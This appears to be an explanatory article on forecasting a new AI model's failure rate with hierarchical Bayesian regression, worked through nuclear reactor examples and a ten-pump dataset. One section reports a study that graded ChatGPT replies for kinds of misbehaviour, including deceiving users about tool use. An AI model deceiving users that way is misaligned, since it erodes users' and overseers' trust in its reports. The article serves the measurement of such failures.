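# Predicting a new AI model's failure rate by regression on earlier models

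## Failure rates, pooled records and the problem of a new unit

A failure rate is the expected number of failures for a given amount of use, such as a thousand hours of running a machine or 100,000 replies from a chatbot. Many machines fail too rarely for their own records to show the rate, so analysts pool the records of similar machines. Nuclear engineers do this for pumps, valves and whole reactors. Hierarchical regression is a way to pool records from machines that differ in known ways, such as age or design. The same mathematics applies to AI models, whose developers want to know before a release how often the new model will misbehave.

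### From component failures to accidents

Nuclear engineers need failure rates for probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a way of estimating how often an accident will happen when it is too rare to count. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) names the *Reactor Safety Study* of October 1975 as the first full-scope use of PRA. Analysts ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes the same three questions from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick and applies them to AI.

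For a reactor, the calculation starts from an initiating event, which the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* defines as a challenge to plant operation. A broken cooling pipe is one example. The analyst then draws an event tree, which branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree for each system shows the combinations of broken parts that would disable it. Some paths through the event tree end in safe recovery and others in damage to the reactor core. The analyst estimates the frequency of each path that ends in core damage and adds these to get the core damage frequency. Later stages assess the release of radioactivity and the harm to people and land, with growing uncertainty at each stage.

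Suppose that a reactor pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and that either of two backup pumps can then prevent core damage. If each pump fails to start on one demand in 100, independently of the other, a pipe break leads to core damage once in ten million years (1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100). If a shared fault, such as bad oil from one delivery, also disables both pumps on one demand in 1,000, core damage becomes about eleven times as frequent. Analysts therefore pay particular attention to problems that can disable several components at once, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) notes. Errors in the component figures matter just as much. If both pumps fail ten times as often as the analyst thinks, core damage from independent pump failures is a hundred times as frequent as estimated.

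AI risk analysts have so far borrowed the framework more than the numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists several obstacles, including that AI systems adapt to new contexts, that their workings are hard to inspect, and that an assessment must cover effects on society as well as technical breakdowns. Touzet and colleagues add the lack of historical data. They also complain that published estimates mostly measure only what a model can do, which they consider an input to a risk model rather than its output. A failure rate is also an input, because it gives the frequency of one step on the way to harm. The harm itself must be estimated separately.

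### Counting failures

The *unit* is the thing whose failure rate the analyst wants to estimate, such as a plant, a pump or one released version of an AI model. *Exposure* is the amount of observed operation, and it comes in two forms.

For a pump that runs all the time, exposure is a number of hours, *t*. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, and one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely, the number of failures *x* follows a Poisson distribution:

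$$P(x \mid \lambda, t) = \frac{(\lambda t)^x e^{-\lambda t}}{x!}$$

The expected count is λ*t*. For a pump that stands idle until an emergency, the natural exposure is a number of demands, *n*. If each demand fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the rest, the count is binomial:

$$P(x \mid p, n) = \binom{n}{x} p^x (1-p)^{n-x}$$

When failures are rare, the two formulas give nearly the same answers, with *np* in place of λ*t*, so analysts can often use whichever is more convenient.

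The obvious estimate of the failure rate is *x*/*t*, failures divided by hours, but the relative error of a Poisson count is about 1/√*x*. The estimate is therefore accurate to within about 10% for a unit with 100 failures and about 50% for a unit with four. For a unit with no failures, the estimate is zero, which is implausible. If a pump's true rate is λ failures per hour, its chance of running for 500 hours without failing is e<sup>−500λ</sup>, which stays above 5% for every rate up to six failures per thousand hours. A pump with this record could therefore be very good or rather bad. Safety equipment tends to have such records because it seldom fails, and newly released AI models tend to have them because they are new.

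### Partial pooling

An analyst with many short records could divide the total number of failures by the total hours and assign the resulting rate to every unit. This method, called complete pooling, gives a precise estimate, but it is wrong for units whose true rates differ. For example, *Bayesian Analysis of Piping Leak Frequency Using OECD/NEA Data* (2010) attributes variation in leak rates between nuclear plants to differences in construction, operation and maintenance. Estimating each unit's rate from its own record allows for such differences, but the estimates are imprecise when each record contains few failures. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a tutorial review, describes partial pooling as an intermediate approach, and says that researchers apply it to patients in drug studies and single cells in gene-expression studies, among other things.

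The standard version for failure rates has two levels. Each unit *i* has a true rate λ<sub>i</sub>, which nobody observes, and the analyst assumes that all the true rates come from one *population distribution*, usually a gamma distribution. Given its rate, each unit produces a Poisson count:

$$\lambda_i \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha, \beta), \qquad x_i \mid \lambda_i \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_i t_i)$$

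The gamma distribution covers only positive numbers. Its mean is α/β, and its standard deviation is 1/√α times the mean, so the larger α is, the less the units vary relative to the mean.

Analysts like the gamma form because the algebra is easy. As a function of λ, the gamma density is proportional to λ<sup>α−1</sup>e<sup>−βλ</sup>, and the Poisson probability of the observed count is proportional to λ<sup>x</sup>e<sup>−λt</sup>. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, and the product is another gamma distribution, with α + *x*<sub>i</sub> in place of α and β + *t*<sub>i</sub> in place of β. In effect the population adds α imaginary failures in β imaginary hours to the unit's own record. The mean of the result is a weighted average:

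$$E[\lambda_i \mid x_i] = \frac{\alpha + x_i}{\beta + t_i} = w_i \frac{x_i}{t_i} + (1 - w_i)\frac{\alpha}{\beta}, \qquad w_i = \frac{t_i}{t_i + \beta}$$

If α = 2 and β = 1,000 hours, the average unit fails twice per thousand hours. The pump with no failures in 500 hours gets a weight of one third on its own record and two thirds on the population average, so its estimate is 1.3 failures per thousand hours instead of zero. A second pump, with 40 failures in 10,000 hours, gets a weight of 0.91 on its own record because that record is longer. Its observed rate is 4.0 failures per thousand hours, and its estimate is 3.8.

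The values of α and β come from the records of all the units together. In the pipe-leak study, the first stage fits a generic distribution to leaks at a group of similar plants, and the second stage updates that distribution with data from one plant. A fuller Bayesian treatment also puts a probability distribution on α and β. This matters when there are few units, because it is then uncertain how much failure rates vary across the population.

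Reactor risk models routinely depend on pooled records. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* supplies industry-wide distributions to the risk models that the NRC maintains for US commercial plants. Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021), in *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, give gamma distributions for failures over time and beta distributions for failures on demand. The beta distribution covers the numbers between zero and one, and it pairs with binomial counts as the gamma pairs with Poisson counts. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies the beta-binomial version to two AI models compared on three question-answering tasks. One of the tasks has few questions, and pooling reduces the noise from it. Forecasting a new model's failure rate requires pooling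 across models rather than tasks.

For a unit with no record, *x* and *t* are zero in the formulas above, so the two-level model's forecast is the population distribution, Gamma(α, β). In the pump example, this *predictive distribution* gives a new pump a mean of 2 failures per thousand hours, with a 90% range from about 0.4 to 4.7. The range is wide because pumps differ. Thousands more hours of operating the existing pumps would give better estimates of α and β, but would not narrow the range below the real spread between pumps. Narrowing it further requires operating the new pump or knowing something about it that sets it apart from the others.

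### Units, failures and exposure for an AI model

Each term of the statistical model needs a new definition for AI, because an AI model does not wear out or seize up. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides one set of definitions. The OpenAI team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive deployments of its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. Another AI model, the grader, read each sampled conversation and judged whether the last reply showed a given kind of misbehaviour. The team tracked 20 kinds, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use, and reported rates per 100,000.

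Under this definition, a failure is a reply that the grader flags, so the failure rate depends on both the model and the grader. A stricter grader would raise the rate even if the model stayed the same. An analyst who pools several models has to use the same grading procedure for all of them, as the OpenAI team did, or some of the differences between models will come from differences in grading.

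The unit of exposure is one reply, which is a demand in the reactor engineer's sense, so the failure count is binomial. Replies are less uniform than hours of steady pumping, because a request for a recipe and a request for help with a weapon give a model very different chances to misbehave. A rate per 100,000 replies is therefore an average over a particular mix of requests. Williams and colleagues left business accounts, traffic from outside software and conversations with attached files out of their sample, and they say that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling on other software, it is also unsettled whether to count calls or tasks. A single task can involve hundreds of calls, and a model that makes twice as many calls per task as another may have a lower failure rate per call but a higher one per task.

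The unit is the hardest of the three to define. Developers change a model's system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before every conversation) and tools without changing its name, so a released version is not a fixed unit, though it seems a natural choice. For the median category in the OpenAI data, the misbehaviour rate varied more within a single deployment than from one deployment to the next. As the team acknowledges, system prompt updates and other adjustments confound that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the variation came from them and how much from changing traffic. Either way, a constant λ for the whole life of a version is an approximation.

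Two other papers measure such differences directly. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) treats each configuration of a single AI system (a system prompt, an instruction format, a setting for how randomly it picks words) as a separate case in a hierarchical model, and estimates how much performance varies among them. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) studies agents on nine benchmarks and uses separate terms for the model, the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) and each pairing of the two. The pairing term accounts for cases where a scaffold helps one model but hurts another. The paper also warns that if two groups of pooled results have no model or scaffold in common, a hierarchical model will still produce a comparison between them, but the data cannot support it.

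A version with a new system prompt or new tools may count as another unit, and the analyst has to choose. Combining the configurations gives a longer record but only an average failure rate across them, while splitting them gives a rate for each from a shorter record. Partial pooling helps with short records, but splitting also fills the pool with very similar units. Two configurations of one model share everything the model learned in training, yet the plain gamma model treats them as no more alike than two models from different companies. Splitting seems right when the change could plausibly affect the failure rate and the logs record when it took effect.

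### A new model outside the pool

Suppose the analyst has settled all this and has good records of four earlier models, with 40, 25, 15 and 8 failures per 100,000 replies. (These figures are also invented.) For a fifth model that is about to come out, the plain model's forecast is the gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as these four rates. It has a mean of 22 and puts about 90% of its probability between 5 and 49.

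The analyst also knows the order in which the models came out. Each was more capable than the last by about the same step, and the fifth is another such step up. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the four rates predicts about 5 failures per 100,000 for the fifth model, at the very bottom of the plain model's range. If the same four rates had come in the opposite order, rising from 8 to 40, the line would predict about 70, well above the top of the range. The plain model gives the same forecast in both cases because its formulas don't include the order of the units. It treats the units as interchangeable before their records come in, a judgement that statisticians call exchangeability.

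Reactor analysts face a mild form of this problem and have a crude remedy, which is to drop old records. US plants have generally performed better since the 1980s and early 1990s, so Idaho National Laboratory's 2020 update used only the most recent 15 years of data for most estimates. This works because next year's pump will probably resemble last year's. An AI developer who drops old models soon has few left, and the new model is more capable than even the most recent of them. Williams and colleagues also caution that past traffic may not match what a more capable model will receive. The analyst knows for certain only that the new model is more capable than every model in the pool, and the gamma-Poisson model has no term for capability.

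## What exchangeability requires and how a covariate restores it

The failure rates λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>n</sub> of *n* units are *exchangeable* if an analyst's joint probability distribution for them stays the same under every relabelling of the units:

$$p(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n) = p(\lambda_{\pi(1)}, \dots, \lambda_{\pi(n)}) \quad \text{for every reordering } \pi \text{ of } 1, \dots, n$$

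Exchangeability requires the analyst to expect the same failure rate from unit 4 as from unit 7, and to consider those two units as likely to resemble each other as any other pair. It is a condition on the analyst's beliefs before any failures are observed, not on the machines.

Exchangeable units need not be identical. *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (Lindley and Smith, 1972) based a general family of hierarchical models on exchangeability. In the published discussion, the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected that schools, for instance, plainly differ. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) replies that Kempthorne confused "exchangeable" with "identical". Suppose a delivery of three pumps contains one bad pump, which fails ten times per thousand hours, and two good ones, which each fail once. Nobody knows which is which, so the analyst gives a probability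 of one third to each of the arrangements (10, 1, 1), (1, 10, 1) and (1, 1, 10). These rates are exchangeable, although the analyst is certain they differ.

Exchangeable quantities are usually not independent, either. In an example from Draper's *Lecture Notes, Part 2 (Conjugate Modeling)* (2017), an analyst expects about 15% of a hospital's heart attack patients to die within 30 days. If 20 of the first 50 die, the analyst will raise the predicted chance of death for the 51st. Pooling depends on this kind of learning, because bad records at several plants are a reason to expect a worse record at the next one.

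### From symmetry to a common population

The link between exchangeability and the two-level model is a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which Hewitt and Savage generalised in 1955. If the units are the start of an endless series, and the rates in every finite part of that series are exchangeable, then the joint distribution must have the form

$$p(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(\lambda_i \mid \varphi)\, p(\varphi)\, d\varphi$$

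φ stands for the parameters of the population distribution, such as α and β for a gamma distribution. The right-hand side is the distribution we get by choosing φ once and then drawing every unit's rate independently from the same population. An analyst who judges the rates exchangeable must reason as if they had been drawn this way, whether or not they were, or else hold inconsistent beliefs. This justifies using a common population distribution.

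Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, stresses that this is an existence theorem. It guarantees that a population distribution exists but generally does not specify which one, and it never supplies the prior distribution for φ, so the gamma form is a further assumption.

The assumption that the series is endless also matters. The delivery of three pumps contains exactly one bad pump, which independent draws from a common population could never guarantee. Few people would call the supply of AI models endless, so an analyst has to be willing to imagine the existing models as the start of a much longer series. Draper compares this with treating the data as a random sample from a larger population, and adds that it is often unclear how far observational data generalise, whatever the analyst's school of statistics.

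Reactor analysts often start from independence assumptions instead. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, reviewed the method behind ZEDB, a German database of failures at nuclear facilities. If φ again stands for the population parameters, the method assumes that:

- given φ, a plant's failure rate is independent of the failure rates and failure counts of all other plants;
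- given its own failure rate, a plant's failure count is independent of φ and of everything about the other plants.

Under these assumptions, records from other plants can change the estimate for one plant only by changing what the analyst believes about φ. If the analyst already knew φ, the other plants' records would have no influence. If the rates were independent even for an analyst who did not know φ, φ would carry no information about any of them, and the two-stage model would make no sense. Rates that are independent draws from one distribution given φ are always exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem supplies the converse, so assuming exchangeability leads to the same model as assuming independent draws given φ. Bunea and colleagues note that with only about ten plants, the prior for φ continues to affect the results however long the plants run, because more hours do not add more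 plants. The same must hold for a pool of ten AI models with millions of conversations each.

A mistaken judgement of exchangeability goes uncorrected for a unit that has not yet run, but it does less harm as the unit builds up its own record, because partial pooling gives more weight to a longer record. Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003), in *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution*, give an example of a plant that has had no failures and four others that have had many. Including data from the others raises the first plant's estimated failure rate from 4.1 to 4.8 per thousand hours when it has run for 100 hours, but makes no visible difference when it has run for 10,000.

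### How knowledge breaks exchangeability

In *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, Lindley and Novick (1981) treat forecasting a new unit's rate as the central case of inference. They describe inference as moving from data on *n* units to a statement about a further unit, and they complain that standard procedures concentrate on the data and neglect the connection to the new unit. In their terms, the connection holds if all *n* + 1 units are exchangeable, so the analyst has to judge whether the new unit is exchangeable with the old ones, as well as whether the old ones are exchangeable with each other.

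Suppose plant 7 is thirty years older than the rest and the analyst believes older plants fail more often. The analyst expects a higher rate from plant 7 than from plant 4 before seeing any failures. Swapping the two labels would change the joint distribution, so the rates are not exchangeable. The same is true of a pool of AI models in which one is much stronger than the others, even if the analyst doesn't know whether stronger models misbehave more or less. If the analyst thinks the strongest and weakest models probably differ more than two middling ones do, the models' rates are not exchangeable, because exchangeability requires every pair to be equally alike.

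Exchangeability depends on what the analyst knows and chooses to use. *Hierarchical Modeling*, a case study in statistical computing, says it typically results from ignoring whatever distinguishes the units, which can be a very poor choice. A reader's comment under *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* gives the example of a large database of medical trials. Someone who knows only that a trial comes from the database can treat it as exchangeable with all the others. After learning that it is a phase 2 trial, they should compare it only with other phase 2 trials.

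Another commenter points out that if a model starts by assuming exchangeability, no data can lead it to drop the assumption. Two records of 24 trials might each contain 12 failures, scattered in one and consecutive in the other. An exchangeable model must give the same forecast for the next trial in both cases, just as the gamma-Poisson model gave the same forecast for a fifth AI model whether the first four failure rates fell or rose. A reply under the same post says that, in regression terms, assuming exchangeability when a covariate is available means setting its coefficient to exactly zero, which is almost never right.

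### The repair

The simplest way to restore exchangeability is to sort the units into groups. Lindley and Smith consider a field trial in which some crop varieties are controls and the rest are experimental. Exchangeability across all the varieties would be inappropriate, but it may be reasonable within each group. Bernardo similarly groups people who take a drug by their combination of dose, sex and ethnic group. Exchangeability among units with equal covariates is called *conditional exchangeability*, and it is a weaker judgement than exchangeability among all units.

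Groups stop working when the covariate is a quantity such as age or training compute, because hardly any two units have the same value. The analyst can instead write the logarithm of the failure rate as a function of the covariates plus a residual:

$$\log \lambda_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the list of unit *i*'s covariates, *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) is the log rate typical of units with those covariates, and the residual ε<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the unit's log rate and *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>). A unit with a residual of 0.7 fails about twice as often as is typical for its covariates, since e<sup>0.7</sup> is about 2. The analyst judges only the residuals to be exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem then gives them a common distribution. Its standard deviation, τ, is the residual spread.

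*Discrepancy-Tolerant Hierarchical Poisson Event-Rate Analyses* (Gaver, 1985) describes a model of this kind for equipment in nuclear plants. The possible covariates include manufacturer, location and plant type, and the residuals follow a normal distribution. The paper does not cover how to fit the coefficients, which requires further equations. Those equations appear with the worked regression on ten pumps.

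### The shape of the function

The repaired model assumes that the residuals are exchangeable and, separately, that *f* has a particular shape. Exchangeable residuals justify pooling units with similar covariates, but a prediction at a covariate value that no unit has had depends entirely on the assumed shape of *f*.

An invented example with two reactor designs shows the difference. One design has two coolant loops, the circuits that carry heat away from the core, and the other has three. Many plants of each design have run for decades, so the analyst knows the typical rates well. Two-loop plants typically have one unplanned shutdown a year, and three-loop plants have two. The residual spread is 0.3. For a new three-loop plant, the forecast is two shutdowns a year, with a 90% range from 1.2 to 3.3. This forecast needs only the residuals to be exchangeable, because the analyst can read the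 typical rate off existing three-loop plants.

Now a company builds the first plant with four loops. The analyst has at least three plausible shapes for *f*:

| Assumed effect of the number of loops | Two loops | Three loops | Four loops (forecast) | 90% range for a four-loop plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra loop doubles the rate | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 to 6.6 |
| Each extra loop adds one shutdown a year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 to 4.9 |
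| Any design with more than two loops has the same rate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 to 3.3 |

All three shapes match both existing designs exactly, so data from another hundred plants with two or three loops would not help the analyst choose between them. Each range covers only the spread of plants around a typical rate that the analyst has assumed. Likewise, the forecast of 5 failures per 100,000 replies for the fifth AI model depended on assuming a straight line. Another curve could pass through the same four rates, then turn upwards and give a forecast of 20.

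Lindley and Novick make a similar point about field trials. Suppose that crop yields are exchangeable given the treatment and the block of land. A farmer can't use this alone to judge the treatments on a new block. Analysts usually also assume that the difference in yield between two treatments is the same on every block, which lets them apply the result to new land.

An analyst who distrusts all three shapes could treat the designs themselves as exchangeable draws from a population of designs. Gelman (2012), in *Examples of the use of hierarchical modeling to generalize to new settings*, recommends an approach of this kind for carrying results from one setting to another, with an extra variance in the model for differences between settings. Two designs provide very little information about that variance. The standard 90% prediction interval for the typical rate of a third design, calculated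 on the log scale, runs from 0.03 to 63 shutdowns a year. Gelman would use a reasonable guess where the data are this thin. If the analyst guesses that typical log rates vary between designs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval for a four-loop plant narrows to between 0.5 and 4.3 shutdowns a year. That interval is usable, but its width depends largely on the guess. The method also ignores the fact that four loops are more than three, so the interval's centre lies between the two existing designs. Gelman says the method comes with no guarantees.

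### Whether data can support the judgement

Lindley and Novick call exchangeability a judgement by the analyst, not a property of the external world, so no data can establish it. They illustrate this with an invented medical trial in which 40 patients receive a treatment and 40 do not. Half of the treated patients recover, against 40% of the untreated. Yet among men the recovery rates are 60% with the treatment and 70% without it, and among women they are 20% and 30%, so a doctor should withhold it from the next patient. The treatment looks better overall only because most of the treated patients were men, who recover more often than women with or without it.

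Lindley and Novick then apply the same numbers to a different example. White and black varieties of a plant replace treatment and control, high yield replaces recovery, and tall and short replace male and female. Now the farmer should sow the white variety, which has the treatment's figures, because variety influences how tall a plant grows, and so its effect on height is part of what the farmer is choosing. The doctor judges the next patient exchangeable with earlier patients of the same sex and treatment, while the farmer judges the next plant exchangeable with all earlier plants of its variety. The two tables are identical, so it is impossible to tell from them which judgement fits which case.

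But the analyst can check some consequences of a judgement of exchangeability. If four AI models are exchangeable and have equal exposure, all 24 possible orders of their failure counts are equally probable (ties aside). A steady fall or a steady rise from the first model to the last then has a probability of 1 in 12, so the trend in the earlier example is only weak evidence against exchangeability. With seven models the probability would be 1 in 2,520. The analyst can check the residuals of a regression in the same way. If they still show a pattern when sorted by release date or developer, they were not exchangeable. Gaver adds that the way the covariates enter the model can alter the apparent distribution of the residuals, so a pattern may mean that *f* has the wrong shape.

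Draper suggests cross-validation. The analyst repeatedly sets some of the data aside, predicts them from the rest, and counts how often the 95% intervals contain the actual values. An analyst who drops exchangeability after a bad result is breaking the Bayesian rules, a point also made in the comment about unbroken runs, but this seems justified if it corrects a mistake. A more serious limitation is that these checks only test predictions for units already in the pool. With random splits, most of those units have close neighbours in the remaining data, unlike a new model beyond the range of the data. Holding out the most capable model and predicting it from weaker ones is closer to the real task.

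### Covariates that the analyst left out

No list of covariates is complete, and whatever the analyst leaves out ends up in the residuals. A reader of Gelman's post who worked in education research asked how any model could allow for the motivation of charter school pupils when nobody had measured it. Another reader replied that the residual variance at least quantifies the uncertainty that the recorded data leave unexplained. That is right unless the new unit has an extreme value of the missing covariate.

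Suppose that an AI model's failure rate depends on its training compute, which the analyst records, and on the share of its use that consists of long autonomous tasks, which the analyst does not record. Each standard deviation of that share across the earlier models adds 0.3 to the log failure rate, and all other unexplained differences in the log rate have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the share is unrelated to compute, the analyst will find a residual spread of about 0.42 (the square root of 0.3² + 0.3²), so the 90% range will run from about half the forecast rate to twice it. A new model whose share is one standard deviation above the average will typically fail 1.35 times as often as forecast, which is within the range. If its share is five standard deviations above the average, it will typically fail 4.5 times as often as forecast, which is far outside the range. The range is no wider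 in the second case because the analyst estimated it from earlier models, none of which had such an extreme share.

If autonomous use grew along with compute in the pool, the compute coefficient in a regression that omits autonomous use would include part of its effect. Forecasts would be good while new models followed the same pattern, and the problem would not show up in the residuals. The forecasts would go wrong for a model with only slightly more compute than its predecessor but far more autonomous use. Developers usually release a new model because it goes further than earlier ones in some respect, possibly one that nobody recorded.

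## The regression model, worked on ten reactor pumps

Ten pumps at Farley 1, a nuclear reactor in Alabama, make a small test case for regression on a covariate, here whether a pump runs continuously or only intermittently. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh analysed the pumps' records in *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates* (1986), and other statisticians have reused the data since.

| Pump | Operation | Failures | Thousand hours | Failures per thousand hours |
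|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | continuous | 5 | 94.32 | 0.053 |
| 2 | intermittent | 1 | 15.72 | 0.064 |
| 3 | continuous | 5 | 62.88 | 0.080 |
| 4 | continuous | 14 | 125.76 | 0.111 |
| 5 | intermittent | 3 | 5.24 | 0.573 |
| 6 | continuous | 19 | 31.44 | 0.604 |
| 7 | intermittent | 1 | 1.048 | 0.954 |
| 8 | intermittent | 1 | 1.048 | 0.954 |
| 9 | intermittent | 4 | 2.096 | 1.908 |
| 10 | intermittent | 22 | 10.48 | 2.099 |

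Together the pumps failed 75 times in 350 thousand hours, or 0.214 times per thousand hours. If they all shared that rate, pump 1 should have had about 20 failures and pump 10 about 2. They had 5 and 22, so the true rates clearly differ.

The covariate accounts for part of the difference. The four continuous pumps had 43 failures in 314.4 thousand hours (0.137 per thousand hours), and the six intermittent ones had 32 in 35.6 thousand hours (0.898). Perhaps starting a pump strains it more than running it. There are exceptions, though. Pump 2 has the second-lowest failure rate despite being intermittent, and pump 6, which is continuous, has a higher failure rate than two of the intermittent pumps. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh therefore overstate the pattern when they describe the intermittent pumps' rates as consistently higher.

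### The equations

Let *y*<sub>i</sub> be the number of failures of unit *i*, since *x* now stands for covariates, and let *t*<sub>i</sub> be its exposure. The regression model is

$$y_i \mid \lambda_i \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_i t_i)$$

$$\log \lambda_i = b_0 + b_1 x_{i1} + \dots + b_k x_{ik} + \varepsilon_i$$

The Poisson line is the same as in the model without covariates. In the other line, the sum of the *b* terms is called the *linear predictor*. It is one choice of the function *f*, and it assumes that the log rate changes linearly with each covariate.

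Statisticians call this logarithm a log link. It keeps every predicted rate above zero and makes each effect multiply the rate. For the pumps, let *x* be 1 for continuous operation and 0 for intermittent. Then *b*<sub>0</sub> is the log rate typical of intermittent pumps, and a continuous pump typically fails e<sup>b<sub>1</sub></sup> times as often as an intermittent one.

Exposure has no coefficient to estimate, because doubling the hours doubles the expected failures. Software for count regression usually has an option for this. In Stata's *bayes* commands, for instance, the option adds the logarithm of exposure with its coefficient fixed at 1.

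The residual ε<sub>i</sub> needs a distribution, and three are in common use:

- **Normal.** The residuals have mean zero and standard deviation τ, so the rates are log-normal around the regression line. Reactor analysts have used this form since the *Reactor Safety Study*.
- **Gamma.** The rate is the regression value times a random factor that follows a gamma distribution with mean 1.
- **Student's t.** This is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, so it allows an occasional unit very far from the line.

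### Shrinkage towards the regression line

In the gamma case, write μ<sub>i</sub> for the exponential of the linear predictor, which is the mean rate of units with the covariates of unit *i*. The true rate is λ<sub>i</sub> = μ<sub>i</sub>*u*<sub>i</sub>, where *u*<sub>i</sub> follows a gamma distribution with both parameters equal to α. This factor has mean 1 and standard deviation 1/√α. Multiplying it by μ<sub>i</sub> gives

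$$\lambda_i \sim \text{Gamma}\left(\alpha, \frac{\alpha}{\mu_i}\right)$$

Bayes' rule updates the two parameters just as it did without covariates, so the posterior mean is

$$E[\lambda_i \mid y_i] = \frac{\alpha + y_i}{\alpha/\mu_i + t_i} = w_i \frac{y_i}{t_i} + (1 - w_i)\,\mu_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\mu_i t_i}{\alpha + \mu_i t_i}$$

The estimate lies between the unit's own observed rate and its regression value μ<sub>i</sub>, which replaces the overall average of the pool. Gaver derived a similar formula in 1985, which shrinks each unit's estimate towards the mean appropriate to its covariates. The weight *w*<sub>i</sub> on the unit's own record depends on μ<sub>i</sub>*t*<sub>i</sub>, the number of failures the analyst would expect from the unit, so an hour from a failure-prone type of pump counts for more than an hour from a reliable type.

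We set α to 1 and use the pooled rates above as the regression values. Pump 7 had one failure in 1.048 thousand hours. Without the covariate, its estimated rate is (1 + 1)/(1/0.214 + 1.048), or 0.35 failures per thousand hours. With the covariate, 0.898 replaces 0.214 and the estimate rises to 0.93.

| Pump | Operation | Own record | Estimate without covariate | Estimate with covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
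| 1 | continuous | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| 2 | intermittent | 0.064 | 0.098 | 0.119 |
| 6 | continuous | 0.604 | 0.554 | 0.516 |
| 7 | intermittent | 0.954 | 0.350 | 0.925 |
| 10 | intermittent | 2.099 | 1.518 | 1.984 |

Pump 1's estimate hardly moves, because the pump has 94 thousand hours of its own data. Adding the covariate moves pump 2's estimate away from its record. That record is unusually good for an intermittent pump, so the model attributes more of it to luck. If pump 2 really is better than its type, for a reason nobody recorded, the covariate has made its estimate worse.

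One pump can strongly affect the estimated rate for its group. Pump 10 had 22 of the 32 intermittent failures, and without it the intermittent rate falls from 0.90 to 0.40. The estimate for pump 7 then drops from 0.93 to 0.56, although pump 7's own data are unchanged. Pump 2 had 44% of the intermittent hours and one failure, and dropping it instead of pump 10 raises the intermittent rate to 1.56.

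Part of this fragility comes from dividing total failures by total hours, which gives long-running pumps more weight than short-running ones. When the true rates differ a lot, each pump is roughly one draw from the population however long it ran, so a plain average of the pumps' rates is more sensible. For the intermittent pumps that average is 1.09, or 0.89 without pump 10. Dividing total failures by total hours also exaggerates how much the covariate helps for pump 7. The pooled rate of 0.214 is low mainly because continuous pumps supplied 90% of the hours, and a population distribution fitted to all ten pumps has a much higher mean.

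### Fitting the model to the pumps

A fitted model estimates α and the coefficients from the data. Nobody observes the true rates, so the analyst averages over them. For the gamma residual this average has an exact formula, the negative binomial distribution:

$$P(y_i) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha + y_i)}{\Gamma(\alpha)\, y_i!} \left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \mu_i t_i}\right)^{\alpha} \left(\frac{\mu_i t_i}{\alpha + \mu_i t_i}\right)^{y_i}$$

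Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The count has mean μ<sub>i</sub>*t*<sub>i</sub> and variance μ<sub>i</sub>*t*<sub>i</sub> + (μ<sub>i</sub>*t*<sub>i</sub>)²/α. The first term of the variance is Poisson noise, which shrinks relative to the squared mean as exposure grows. The second term comes from real differences between units and stays a constant fraction of the squared mean. *Empirical Bayes* means choosing the α and coefficients that make the observed counts most probable, then using those values in the posterior formula as if they were known.

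Without the covariate, this method gives α = 0.82 and a mean rate of 0.65 for the ten pumps. With the covariate, it gives α = 1.30 and mean rates of 0.20 for continuous pumps and 1.07 for intermittent ones. The standard deviation of the true rates falls from 110% of the mean to 88% of the regression value. The covariate reduces the spread, as Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh had predicted, but most of the spread remains.

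The estimate for pump 7 rises from 0.79 to 1.02, far less than in the illustration. The covariate matters much more for a new pump, where it changes the forecast mean from 0.65 for any pump to 0.20 for a continuous pump and 1.07 for an intermittent one.

Vanja Dukic of the University of Colorado has published code that fits the same regression with normal residuals. The coefficient for continuous operation is −1.69, with a standard error of 0.70. A pump that runs continuously therefore typically fails 0.18 times as often as one that runs intermittently, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.72. Ten pumps are enough to show the direction of the effect but too few to estimate its size precisely. With gamma residuals the coefficient is almost the same, −1.67.

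The residual spread τ in the normal version is 0.95, which is large. A new intermittent pump typically fails 0.70 times per thousand hours, with a 90% range from 0.15 to 3.3. Allowing for the uncertainty in *b*<sub>0</sub> widens the range to between 0.12 and 4.0. Most of the width comes from real differences between pumps of the same type.

### A published model with two more coefficients

Draper proposed a more flexible model for these pumps in 1996, and the software company SAS uses it as a worked example. The model has normal residuals and estimates a separate intercept and coefficient on log operating time for each type of pump, instead of fixing the coefficient at 1. This makes five parameters for ten pumps.

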